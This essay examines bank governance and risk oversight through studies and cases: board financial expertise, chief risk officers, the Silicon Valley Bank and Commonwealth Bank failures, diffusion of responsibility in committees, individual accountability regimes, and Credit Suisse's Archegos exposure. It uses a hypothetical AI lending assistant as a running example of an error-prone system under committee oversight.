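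The other explanation is overconfidence. Directors with financial careers may have asked fewer questions because they believed they could judge mortgage securities well. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, found that more financial expertise on the supervisory boards of 200 German regional cooperative banks was associated with more risk and no better performance between 2004 and 2009. They suspect that entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. The shareholder explanation fits cooperative banks less well because they belong to their members and have no traded shares whose price risk-taking could raise.

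For the American banks, the evidence somewhat favors the shareholder explanation. The link between experts and risk was strongest at large banks, where shareholders could most plausibly expect a government rescue. But a $4 billion bank counted as large in this sample, and few people would have expected the government to rescue one that size. The better share returns in 2006 are consistent with both explanations, because risks that have not yet led to losses look good whether or not the people taking them understood them. Minton and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their existing plans.

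Banks that already wanted more risk may also have recruited more financial experts, perhaps because they needed people who could follow the business. Minton and colleagues compared banks with one another because too few boards changed enough over six years to compare each bank with its own past. They acknowledge that banks with a taste for risk might have done even worse without the experts. The results still undermine the claim that adding more finance professionals to a board reliably makes a bank safer. Risk was also lower where more directors were independent, even with such a rough measure of independence.

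### What happened when banks appointed chief risk officers

Chief risk officers specialise in measuring and limiting risk, expertise that many of the directors in Minton and colleagues' sample may have lacked. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Pernell, Jung and Dobbin asked why banks' holdings of new and complex derivatives rose sharply even after many banks had appointed chief risk officers.

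Pernell and her colleagues followed the derivatives holdings of the 157 largest US banks from 1995 to 2010. Banks with a chief risk officer (CRO) were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which were swaps, credit derivatives (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) and privately traded options, according to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked at the time. The same banks were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and simpler. If banks with CROs had merely been growing faster or trading more of everything, their use of futures and forwards should have risen too.

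The researchers propose two ways in which CROs could have raised risk. The first is through a change in their aims. Banks relied on risk managers during the turbulent 1980s, but these managers lost influence in the boom of the 1990s and began to present themselves as people who could raise profits. Their new goal was to maximise risk-adjusted return, meaning profit relative to the risk taken. For example, a lending desk might earn $6 million a year with $30 million at risk, a return of 20%, while a derivatives desk earns $4 million with $10 million at risk, a return of 40%. A CRO with this goal would tell the bank to expand the derivatives desk.

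The advice is sound only if the $10 million is right. Suppose the derivatives desk also has a 2% chance each year of losing $250 million, which the bank's measurements miss because it has never happened. That loss costs $5 million a year on average, more than the desk earns. Yet the desk has a 90% chance of going five years without it, and during that time it will look like the best business in the bank. A CRO whose job was to improve the ratio would have less reason to ask what the measurements had missed than one whose job was to prevent disasters.

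The other proposed mechanism is moral licensing, the tendency of people who have done something good to feel freer to do something questionable. *Moral-psychological mechanisms of rebound effects from a consumer-centered perspective* distinguishes two versions, credits and credentials. With credits, people know that an act is wrong but feel that an earlier good deed makes up for it. With credentials, the earlier deed changes how they see the act, so that it no longer seems wrong. In an example from *Licensing via Credentials*, restaurant staff were more likely to turn away a Black couple who broke the dress code if they had already turned away a white couple for the same reason, presumably because they now felt sure nobody would think them prejudiced.

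Pernell and colleagues extend the idea to organisations. They argue that once a bank had appointed a CRO, its trading desk managers felt that the bank was handling risk properly and policed their own trades less. This goes beyond the psychological research, in which the person who relaxes is usually the one who did the good deed. The desk managers may simply have thought that checking was now someone else's job. Either way, appointing a specialist could leave a bank with less checking overall if the desks cut back by more than the specialist added.

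It is difficult to show that CROs caused the increase. Banks chose when to appoint one, and a bank planning to expand in credit derivatives had a good reason to hire someone who understood them. In that case, its holdings would have risen even without the CRO. New federal laws in the early 2000s prompted many of the appointments, because chief executives wanted to show that they were taking risk seriously, so the timing depended somewhat less on each bank's own plans. But the market for credit derivatives also grew rapidly in those years.

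Larger holdings do not always mean more risk, either, because a bank that lends at fixed rates can use swaps to protect itself against a rise in interest rates. Holdings also do not show whether a CRO recommended a trade, opposed it or never heard of it, so both mechanisms remain inferences. A record of what CROs approved would help to test the first mechanism, and a count of limit breaches on the desks before and after the CRO's appointment would help to test the second.

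Many Canadian banks also appointed CROs before the crisis without getting into nearly as much trouble with derivatives. Pernell wonders whether Canadian CROs had different aims, or whether chief executives and investors kept them under better control. In the United States, Ellul and Yerramilli similarly found lower tail risk at banks with stronger risk functions. The two American findings are compatible, because a bank can appoint a CRO without giving the risk function much strength. We can infer little about a CRO's aims or authority from the appointment alone.

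### Technology committees and reported breaches

Some companies have set up a board technology committee, partly to draw directors' attention to risks that finance professionals understand poorly. *The Relationship between Board-Level Technology Committees and Reported Security Breaches* (Higgs, Pinsker and colleagues, 2018) found that companies with such a committee were more likely to report a breach than those without one, mainly where the committee was new.

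Better detection could explain this even if the committees improved security. For example, a company might suffer ten breaches a year and detect three. If its new technology committee pays for better monitoring and some repairs, the company might suffer eight breaches the next year and detect five. Reported breaches would have risen by two-thirds while actual breaches fell by a fifth. A company may also set up a committee because it has just suffered an attack or expects one, in which case the danger came before the committee. As a committee matures, the effect of repairs should begin to outweigh that of better detection, which would fit the weaker link at companies with older committees.

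The lending committee would face the same problem with its weekly count of errors. If the risk staff read more conversations, the count will rise even though the assistant hasn't changed. Members who treat every rise as a failure will discourage staff from checking. Those members would do better to ask how many conversations the staff checked and how they chose them.

Shares normally fall when a company discloses that outsiders have broken into its systems. Higgs and colleagues also found that they fell less at companies with a technology committee. Investors apparently saw the committee as a sign that the company would deal with the problem. Their confidence might be justified, but it isn't evidence of what the committees did.

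Having a technology committee is also an indirect measure of technology expertise, since its members could be three former finance chiefs. Even members with real expertise may have the wrong kind. A director who spent twenty years keeping a bank's computers running knows a lot about outages and break-ins, but the lending assistant could be secure, never go offline, and still tell customers the wrong price for a loan. This director and a former machine-learning researcher would both look like technology experts in the short biographies in an annual report. A study that counted them together would have the same weakness as one that counts accountants and hedge fund managers together.

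### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had accomplished directors, but it failed in March 2023 because of one of the oldest risks in banking. According to Bank Director, its board in 2020 included a former global vice chairman of a big accounting firm, a former senior Treasury official, a former deputy head of a federal bank regulator and several venture capitalists. Several of these directors would probably have counted as financial experts in Minton and colleagues' study.

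SVB's holding company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as technology start-ups deposited the money they had raised. By the end of 2022, insurance did not cover 94% of the deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. The company had put much of the money into long-dated mortgage securities. It had $212 billion in assets, of which 55% were securities, and it had classified 78% of those as investments that it would hold to maturity. That comes to about $91 billion. These securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, which means that their value falls by roughly 6.2% for each percentage point that interest rates rise:

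Loss if rates rise by 2 points ≈ 6.2 × 2% × $91 billion ≈ $11 billion

Accounting rules let the company keep such securities on its balance sheet at cost, so the loss didn't appear there. The bank would realize the loss if depositors wanted their money back and it had to sell the securities.

The company had limits on this kind of risk, and it had breached the long-term ones on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with the breach by changing its assumptions about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank, as staff recount in the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review. A simple example shows how that works. A bank has $100 of assets with a duration of five years, $90 of deposits and $10 of equity, and a limit under which a two-point rise in rates may not reduce the value of its equity by more than $4. The assets would lose $10. Deposits that stay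 at a low interest rate save the bank money when rates rise, and the longer the bank assumes they will stay, the more it can subtract from the loss:

If deposits have a duration of one year: 10 − (90 × 1 × 2%) = $8.20 lost, a breach

If deposits have a duration of four years: 10 − (90 × 4 × 2%) = $2.80 lost, within the limit

The bank still has the same assets and depositors. The reviewers called SVB's assumptions "counterintuitive". Over the same period, SVB removed hedges against rising interest rates because managers were focused on short-term profits. From July 2022 it repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals. Managers arranged more sources of funding, but too slowly, and switched to less conservative assumptions for the tests.

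Whoever changed the deposit assumption must have known enough about measuring interest rate risk to know which number would bring the company back within its limit, so ignorance alone doesn't explain what happened at SVB. Technical knowledge can help a manager reduce a risk or merely remove it from a report, and directors need some of the same knowledge to tell which has happened. A board member who saw only that the breach was over would have had no reason to ask further.

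Supervisors had found that the board lacked such knowledge. In a May 2022 letter that became public after the failure, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2023) and California's bank regulator told the directors that none of them had relevant experience managing risk at a large financial institution. The Federal Reserve's later review, *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, says that both the board and the risk staff had too little experience for a company of more than $200 billion. Directors suited to a bank a third of that size had stayed on as the bank grew. One of them told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

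The letter also describes a lack of independence. The risk committee had never met the CRO in private, and it relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance. By contrast, the chairs in Stulz and colleagues' interviews dealt with their CROs privately. SVB's management-level risk committees gave advice but made no decisions, and they did not need charters. Committees in the business lines made most of the decisions about risk, so a risk expert on an advisory committee could have correctly opposed a proposal without stopping it.

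SVB then had no CRO for roughly a year (Fortune, 2023). The vacancy can't have helped, but it explains only part of the problem, because the bank had begun breaching its interest rate limits years earlier. In the May 2022 letter, supervisors described a risk function that either lacked authority or had not used the authority it had. A new CRO in the same position could not have done much more than the previous one.

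Directors most clearly knew about a problem and failed to act on it when they set executive pay. Several executives had failed to meet their objective of building a risk programme suitable for a large bank. The chair of the compensation committee told supervisors that its members knew about the weakness but decided not to reduce bonuses, because they feared that executives, who already earned less than their peers elsewhere, would leave. More training in interest rate risk would not have changed that decision. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* adds that the committee relied solely on the chief executive's recommendations when setting the pay of other senior executives.

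Experience of earlier bank failures might have led SVB's directors to overestimate how long they would have to respond to a run. Washington Mutual lost $19 billion of deposits over 16 days in 2008. SVB's depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March 2023, and managers expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion the next day. Together, these withdrawals would have been about 85% of the bank's deposits. A director who remembered 2008 would have been right to worry about a run, but might still have approved an emergency plan that took a week to carry out.

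The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) warns that its staff wrote the review in under seven weeks, knowing which facts had turned out to matter. They also worked for the institution that had supervised SVB. Still, the supervisory letter dates from more than nine months before the failure, so hindsight can't explain its criticisms of the board. It is less clear that a better-qualified board would have saved the bank. Directors with experience at larger banks might have questioned the new deposit assumption, or they might have accepted it from a chief executive whose shares had nearly tripled in three years.

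The supervisors had much of what SVB's directors lacked, since they knew how to assess a bank's risks, did not work for SVB, and had authority to demand changes. They knew the bank had breached its interest rate limits and still rated its management of that risk satisfactory. When the company failed, they had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar firms, and had spent more than seven months drafting an informal enforcement action that they never delivered. In 2026 the Fed commissioned an outside review from the firm Starling Trust Sciences, whose first report reassesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell, 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*). According to Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says*, the initial findings are that a "culture of risk aversion" among supervisory staff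 and the spreading of decisions across too many people contributed to the failure.

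## Diffusion of responsibility in committees

Diffusion of responsibility is people's tendency to do less about a problem when others share responsibility for it, as may have happened among Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. Committee members share responsibility so that they can check one another, but this can also lead each member to expect a colleague to act.

### The seizure experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Darley and Latané were responding to a *New York Times* story, later shown to be inaccurate, that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese without helping her. Each subject, a New York University student, sat alone in a room and discussed college life with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his next turn he began to choke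 and beg for help. Only his microphone was on, so the subject could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

Some students believed that nobody else could hear him, and others believed that one or four more people were listening.

| Who the student thought was listening | Number of students | Reported the seizure before the voice cut out | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
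| The student and one other | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Many of the students who did nothing were visibly worried. Their hands trembled, and they asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought these students were still deciding what to do. Students in the larger groups also said the other listeners had not affected what they did, so asking committee members whether they leave things to each other may not reveal much.

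The victim needed only one person to act. If each of n listeners reports the seizure with probability P, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − P)^n. Using the shares who reported before the voice cut out, after about two minutes:

One listener: 85%

Two listeners: 1 − 0.38^2 ≈ 86%

Five listeners: 1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 84%

In this experiment, sharing responsibility mostly delayed help. Five hesitant people were together about as likely to help as one person alone, but after 45 seconds about half of lone listeners had reported the seizure, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had done so.

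Darley and Latané suggested that people in a group feel less responsible, expect less blame, and may assume that someone else is already dealing with the problem. That assumption should matter less in a meeting, where members can see that nobody has spoken. It could matter more between committees, since the members of one rarely see what another is doing.

Recent studies that ask people to imagine an emergency have found weaker effects. In *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, about 1,560 people read about a man's violence towards his partner. Those who read that there were other witnesses thought a bystander had slightly less responsibility, but the difference explained under 1% of the variation in their answers, and they were not significantly less willing to call the police. In *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, people were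 less inclined to call the police or help the victim if others were present, but no less inclined to confront the harasser or ask others for help. People may be braver in a questionnaire than in the street, but security camera footage of real incidents has also raised doubts about how consistent the effect is. The 1968 percentages come from small groups of students who couldn't speak to one another, so they can't be applied directly to a risk committee.

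### Other ways for a group to go wrong

Diffusion of responsibility is easy to confuse with other causes of bad group decisions. Groupthink is pressure for agreement that leads members to suppress doubts, including their own. In group polarization, discussion moves members towards a stronger version of what most of them already favoured. Groups also fail to pool information that only some members have. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 by giving students different sets of facts about candidates for student president. The groups mostly discussed the facts everyone had, and often failed to choose the candidate favoured by the full set of facts.

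Suppose the ten-member lending committee is deciding whether employees can stop checking every application that the assistant fills in. The engineer ran the tests before the supplier's latest update.

| Effect | What happens at the meeting | What members believe as they leave |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | All ten notice the date of the tests, and each leaves it to somebody else to mention it | The tests are out of date |
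| Groupthink | One member mentions the date, her colleagues assure her that the engineers are careful, and she drops the point | The tests are good enough |
| Group polarization | Most members arrive wanting to end the checks for small loans, and after an hour of hearing each other's reasons they end them for all loans | The bolder decision is the right one |
| Failure to pool information | The engineer knows about the update, the lawyer about two complaints and the operations manager about errors that employees have been correcting, but the discussion stays on the revenue forecast, which everyone has read | Nothing much is wrong |

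The minutes might record a unanimous vote in every case, but interviewing the members separately afterwards could show which case had occurred. This matters because the remedies differ. Making one member responsible for checking the age of the tests would deal with diffusion, but the lawyer's two complaints would come out only if the chair asked each member what they knew that wasn't in the papers.

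### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled diffusion of responsibility in 1985 with a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose all n members of the committee know about the old tests. If anyone objects, the committee postpones the vote and every member gains b, perhaps by avoiding a scandal that would hurt their careers. Whoever objects loses c, in extra work and annoyed colleagues. Since c is smaller than b, a member would object if she expected everyone else to keep quiet, but she would rather somebody else did.

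Suppose each member keeps quiet with the same probability, q. A member who objects gets b − c for certain. A member who keeps quiet gets b unless the other n − 1 members all keep quiet too, which is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. In equilibrium the two choices must be worth the same, or everyone would prefer one of them:

b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The problem goes unmentioned if all n members keep quiet:

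Chance that nobody objects = q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If objecting costs a tenth of what it gains each member, so that c/b = 0.1, the results are:

| Members | Chance that a given member objects | Chance that nobody objects |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |

The chance that nobody objects never rises above c/b, here 10%, however large the committee is. The cost of objecting therefore matters more than the number of members. If c/b is 0.5, a committee of ten stays silent 46% of the time. Cutting it to two members would lower that to 25%, but keeping all ten and reducing c/b to 0.1 would lower it to 7.7%.

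The model assumes that every member has noticed the problem and that a single objection is enough. It also assumes that members all have the same amount to gain and lose, care only about their own interests, and decide at the same time. In a real meeting, members can wait to see whether anyone else will speak, and a sponsor can often persuade a lone objector to back down.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular member always objects and the rest always keep quiet, so the problem never goes unmentioned. But the members have to know who is supposed to speak, which they would if a rule named one person.

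A larger committee can still do better if its members notice different things. Suppose each member has only a 20% chance of spotting the old date, independently of the others. On a committee of ten, a member who spots it faces a 13% chance (0.8^9) that all nine colleagues have missed it. Speaking up is worth 0.13b to her on average and costs 0.1b, so she speaks, as does anyone else who has noticed. The committee misses the problem only if nobody spots it:

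Two members: 0.8^2 = 64%

Ten members: 0.8^10 ≈ 11%

A small committee has the advantage when everyone can see the problem, and a large one has it when few people would notice it. That may be part of why Jiang and Ji found lower risk at banks whose committees had more members.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), the country's bank supervisor, ordered an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest financial institution, after a series of scandals. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) reports what the three-member panel found over six months from interviews, staff surveys and committee minutes.

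The bank's controls against money laundering had been poor for years, and many people knew it. Internal auditors issued a "Red" report, their most serious kind, in 2013, 2015 and 2016. In 2015 they wrote that there had been no progress on a problem from 2013 because nobody was responsible for the process. Several business unit heads also had serious concerns between 2014 and 2016, and some told the risk staff or made changes within their units. Yet the Executive Committee, where all these people met every week, did not respond collectively until March 2016. The following year AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, took the bank to court.

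Under its charter the Executive Committee could give advice but make no decisions, and members described it to the panel as an "advisory panel" to the chief executive. Each member ran a unit and seldom questioned how the others ran theirs. This slowed the bank's response to a problem with its credit card insurance. In April 2015 auditors found that about 64,000 customers had bought the insurance while unemployed, although it would not pay out for unemployment if they stayed out of work. One unit issued the policies, another sold them, and the two disagreed about what to do. The committee had no power to settle the matter, and the bank announced only in March 2018 that it would stop selling the product.

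Responsibility also fell between committees of the board. The audit committee discussed the second Red report in August 2015 without formally asking the risk committee to consider it. Directors who sat only on the risk committee could not remember receiving any of the Red reports on money laundering. The audit committee dealt with new findings but did not check that managers had fixed old ones, and the risk committee concentrated on financial risks. Each committee's chair also sat on the other committee and could have passed the problem on.

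Laker and colleagues also blamed the bank's friendliness. Senior staff remembered a combative culture before 2011 and were determined not to go back to it. Some of them came to treat any serious challenge as a failure to collaborate, which in the volunteer's dilemma would give each person more to lose by objecting. In July 2017 the Executive Committee's minutes recorded that people tended to "over consult" because they did not know which forum could decide. Speaking up also seemed riskier to middle managers, 68% of whom were confident that the bank would protect them if they reported misconduct through a confidential channel, compared with 95% of the most senior managers surveyed.

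The bank was also slow to fix the problems that staff did report. As in the seizure experiment, much of the harm from sharing responsibility came from delay. After the chief executive ran a campaign encouraging staff to speak up, the number of problems they recorded rose by 24% in 2016. But over three years, the time it took to resolve serious problems rose from 200 days to 275. In one check in December 2014, auditors found that managers had closed four out of five money-laundering issues without fully dealing with the risk.

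When something went wrong, it was hard to hold anyone responsible. In September 2017 the management committee that reviews bonuses considered an analysis of one failure, which concluded that "no one person or team could be held accountable" because the process was so complex. The committee decided to stop accepting complexity as an explanation. The system that recorded the bank's collateral, such as mortgages, had been without an owner in the business since 2006. Auditors pointed this out in 2014. The chief executive eventually made two managers jointly accountable for the system, and the bank then upgraded it over 2016 and early 2017.

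Diffusion of responsibility can't explain everything that happened at Commonwealth Bank. Laker and colleagues also describe a weak compliance department, complacency after years of high profits, and bonuses that barely changed when things went wrong. A single inquiry can't separate these causes. APRA later asked 36 financial institutions to assess themselves and concluded that the bank's weaknesses were not unique to it, according to InvestorDaily's *Financial sector rife with complacency and poor culture* (2019).

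People at Commonwealth Bank generally understood who was accountable within each unit. The gaps were in risks that several units shared, and they remained even though every unit had a named head. Laker and colleagues therefore recommended that each head answer for a product from start to finish, even where another department does some of the work, and that all the executives be collectively responsible for raising problems that cross units. A bank can counter the diffusion that a collective duty seems to invite by attaching consequences to it. After a failure at Commonwealth Bank's New Zealand subsidiary, the manager responsible lost their whole bonus, and the subsidiary's chief executive, finance chief and chief risk officer were also paid less.

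The changes seem to have lasted. Promontory, the consultancy that had monitored the reforms for APRA, went back in late 2025. Its *RAP Sustainability Review* (2026) reports that the improvements have held and that the consultants saw no evidence of an overly collegial culture, but it warns that continued financial success could weaken challenge again. Commonwealth Bank commissioned the review and supplied the information for it.

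### Naming one accountable person

British politicians had drawn a similar conclusion about their own banks after the 2008 crisis. According to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn, committee decisions had made it difficult for regulators to work out who was responsible for a breach. In 2013 a parliamentary commission complained that senior executives were sheltering behind an "accountability firewall". The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, introduced in response, began in March 2016. Hickman (2022), in *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?*, describes it as a shift from collective responsibility towards individual accountability.

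Regulators must approve each senior manager before appointment, and each manager has a written statement of responsibilities. Banks also keep a map of how managers' responsibilities fit together. The bank itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could still do significant harm are fit for their jobs.

Committees can still make decisions under this system. But if the lending assistant misled customers, the regulator would ask the senior manager responsible for small-business lending what she had done to prevent it. To penalise her, it would have to prove that she had not taken reasonable steps. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation* explains that the standard is what a reasonable manager with her role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. *New UK Regime to Strengthen Senior Management Accountability*, by Yonge,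 Howse and Harding, reports that the government had intended to put the burden of proof on managers but dropped the idea in October 2015.

Australia introduced its Banking Executive Accountability Regime for large banks in July 2018, two months after APRA published the Commonwealth Bank report. Banks had to register their accountable executives and directors and map who answered for which risks, and APRA could disqualify people who failed to meet their obligations. The Financial Accountability Regime replaced it for banks in March 2024 and extended similar duties to insurers and pension trustees a year later, according to APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime (FAR)*. The newer rules also require institutions to assign each function on a list of key functions to a named person. This should make it harder to leave something like Commonwealth Bank's collateral system without an owner.

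Enforcement has so far hardly tested individual accountability rules where responsibility is most diffuse. In Britain, the first case under the conduct rules for senior managers ended in a fine for TSB's former chief information officer, according to Linklaters' *PRA takes the UK's first enforcement action*. The second case about whether a senior manager took reasonable steps concerned Iain Hunter, the former chief executive of Wyelands Bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £119,000 for poor record-keeping and breaches of the limits on large exposures. At various times, Hunter had done some or all of the work of the chief executive, chief risk officer and finance chief. JD Supra's *Former chief executive of bank fined* calls this unusual and says that responsibility for problems with systems and controls is unlikely to rest with one senior manager. The Australian Prudential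 Regulation Authority disqualified two directors of Xinja Bank, a decision that *From theory to enforcement* (Nixon, McInnes and colleagues, 2025) calls a significant milestone.

### Whether the regimes work

Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh surveyed people at 15 Australian organisations and interviewed 41 accountable executives and their subordinates for *Does executive accountability enhance risk management and risk culture?* (2023). They concluded that the 2018 accountability regime made executives feel more accountable and encouraged them to be more diligent. Macquarie University's *Banking anti-misconduct rules bring bosses into line* reports that directors and assurance staff also found their jobs easier because they knew who was "on the hook". The benefits varied from bank to bank.

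Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks* reports that the trade association UK Finance got similar answers from 60 senior managers at 25 British institutions. The managers described more caution about risk and a real change in attitudes.

These evaluations rely mostly on self-reports from people in the industry. Executives who are now legally required to be diligent have an obvious reason to say they are. None compares losses or misconduct at covered firms with those at similar firms outside the regime, so the evaluations are stronger evidence of clearer responsibilities than of any improvement in banks' safety.

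Both countries are now cutting the paperwork. In July 2025 the British government and regulators proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April after 58 responses, confirms that the government plans to take the certification of less senior staff out of statute and let regulators write lighter rules. The government also plans to let banks appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulators, without waiting for approval, and to repeal the detailed statutory provisions on statements of responsibilities. Firms had complained that they carried out thousands of assessments a year to issue certificates of little value. A minority of respondents said that certification reinforces accountability below the top level.

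The regulators made the changes that needed no new law at the same time, and most took effect on 24 April 2026, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026). The changes that need a new law depend on a bill that had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026).

In June 2026 APRA and Australia's markets regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), announced that they would remove the list of key functions from the Financial Accountability Regime, which they run jointly. Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime* (2026) describes this as a sensible way to reduce the burden without lowering standards. According to ASIC (2026), the government also proposes that firms hand over their accountability maps only on request.

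Cutting annual certificates seems reasonable, since they do little to settle who should act on a shared problem. Cutting the list of key functions is harder to justify, because without it institutions will have to notice for themselves when a function has no owner, which Commonwealth Bank repeatedly failed to do. Some respondents to HM Treasury similarly worried that reducing the number of senior roles could leave gaps in accountability at complex firms.

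### Does personal liability make people less open?

Critics of these regimes argue that people who fear punishment protect themselves. A manager might ask six colleagues to approve a decision to make the file look good, which would bring back the over-consultation that the rules were supposed to end. She might also put less in writing, or wait to report a mistake until a lawyer has read the email. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, liability gives the named person more to lose by staying silent, but also more to lose by speaking up if the error is her own.

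Taylor's *Academics warn of consequences for APRA from BEAR* reports that three legal academics raised a version of this concern before the Australian regime began, warning a parliamentary committee that it could change how banks viewed APRA. A supervisor relies on banks for information, and they may share less if it can also end their executives' careers. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh's research also shows some sign of defensive behaviour, since the drawback people mentioned most was the work of documenting that they had taken reasonable steps.

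The same research is also the best evidence against the objection. Sheedy and Canestrari-Soh found little sign of excessive fear, trouble recruiting executives, or managers retreating into their own departments. In a passage that Banking Day's *Embracing the BEAR* quotes, they say that clear accountability has "an empowering effect" because people make decisions and solve problems. Shared responsibility had also not made Commonwealth Bank open with its regulators, since the bank was legalistic and defensive with them before the regime applied to any of its executives.

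This evidence is only partly reassuring. The study appeared in 2023, two years before APRA disqualified the Xinja directors, and executives may have been relaxed about a power they had rarely or never seen APRA use. The interviewees probably did not include anyone who had left the industry to avoid the new duties.

What regulators choose to punish may strongly affect how much managers tell them. Several recent British cases concern managers who withheld information. In June 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority decided to fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 for failing to disclose information (Lewis Silkin, *FCA Decides To Fine Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor £99,600 For Disclosure Failings*, 2026). Stephenson Harwood's *FCA Decision Notice in the case of Carlos Ricardo Fuenmayor* describes the case as part of a trend of action over non-disclosure. Such penalties give managers a reason to tell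 the regulator more, but a heavy fine on someone who had promptly reported an honest mistake would discourage disclosure.

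## Deference to business lines and what reduces it

Deference means yielding to the business line's judgement despite having the duty and formal right to oppose it. Naming one accountable person doesn't eliminate it, because a manager who knows it is her job to object may still give way, whether in a committee of ten or in a conversation between two people.

### What counts as deference

Suppose the head of small-business lending wants employees to stop checking the applications that the assistant fills in. The risk manager on the committee thinks it is too soon, but a month later the checks have ended. She deferred only if she kept her doubts and voted yes anyway because the sponsor seemed sure and the launch date was close. She may instead have studied a new sample of errors and changed her mind, in which case the oversight worked. Or the chief executive may have overruled her, or the lending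 team may have deceived her by leaving the worst errors out of the sample.

If the chief executive overruled a committee member, the minutes should record it. But if the member approved the proposal, they won't show whether she deferred to its sponsor or changed her mind. Private messages are better evidence, since people often tell a colleague what they didn't tell the meeting. An investigator can also check whether the member asked for anything the sponsor hadn't already offered, and whether she gave only the sponsor's reasons.

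The remedies also differ. More authority would help a risk manager whom the chief executive keeps overruling, and her own access to the data would protect her from deception. Neither would do much for a manager who already has both and doesn't use them.

### Why risk staff give way

The business line usually knows more about its product than the risk function does, so some deference is sensible. Deference becomes dangerous on questions that product knowledge can't answer, such as how large a loss the bank can bear. It is harder for the risk function to resist the business line when nobody can measure the risk well. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) cites René Stulz's point that risk management easily gets caught up in a firm's internal politics once it moves beyond established quantitative models.

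The business line also earns the money that pays the risk staff, which gives its managers influence over careers. A risk manager may need their good opinion for a promotion, or may hope to join the business later. Even a CRO can be in this position. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk committee relied on the chief executive to judge the CRO's performance.

Finally, an objection has a certain cost and an uncertain benefit. Say that delaying the assistant by a month would cost $400,000 in revenue, and that launching it now carries a 2% chance of having to pay customers $30 million, a danger that the delay would remove:

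Expected cost of launching now = 2% × $30 million = $600,000

The delay is worth it, but the $400,000 is in the sponsor's budget, while the 2% is an estimate the sponsor can dispute. If the committee delays the launch, there is a 98% chance that it prevented no harm, and nobody will see any harm it did prevent. So even a risk manager who always makes the right decision will seem to cost the bank $400,000 with each delay.

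### How Credit Suisse's exposure to Archegos grew

All these pressures were present at Credit Suisse before March 2021, when it lost about $5.5 billion on Archegos Capital Management, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's family fortune. Archegos's banks lost about $10 billion in total (Hetzner, 2021), more than half of it at Credit Suisse. The law firm Paul, Weiss investigated for a committee of the bank's directors, conducting over 80 interviews and collecting more than 10 million documents and other data. Its findings appear in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

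Archegos placed most of its bets on share prices through swaps. Credit Suisse paid Archegos any rise in the price of a share, and Archegos paid the bank any fall, plus interest. The bank bought the shares itself, so it neither gained nor lost when prices moved, as long as Archegos paid. If Archegos defaulted, the bank would have to sell a large number of shares as their prices fell. The bank took a deposit from Archegos, called initial margin, to cover that risk.

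In 2019 Archegos asked for lower margins and mentioned that another bank offered better terms. Credit Suisse cut its standard rate on Archegos's swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so it shrank as a share of the position when prices rose. Take a $100 million position with a deposit of $7.5 million. The shares double in value, and the bank pays Archegos its $100 million gain. Archegos then defaults, and the shares fall by 20% before the bank can sell them:

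Loss with the fixed deposit = (20% × $200 million) − $7.5 million = $32.5 million

Loss with a deposit kept at 20% of current value = $40 million − $40 million = 0

Dynamic margin is a deposit that changes with the value and riskiness of a position. Credit Suisse already used it for the shares that Archegos bought with ordinary loans, but not for its swaps. The 2019 deal allowed the bank to charge more margin when Archegos's holding of a share grew large relative to daily trading in it. Holdings regularly grew that large, but the bank never charged more.

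Two teams monitored the bank's exposure to Archegos. Prime Services Risk was part of the business that served hedge funds, and its head reported to that business's leaders. Credit Risk Management was part of the independent risk function and set two limits for Archegos. The first was $20 million of potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, excluding the worst 5% of outcomes. The second was a $250 million loss in a simulated crash in which shares fell 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging markets and Japan.

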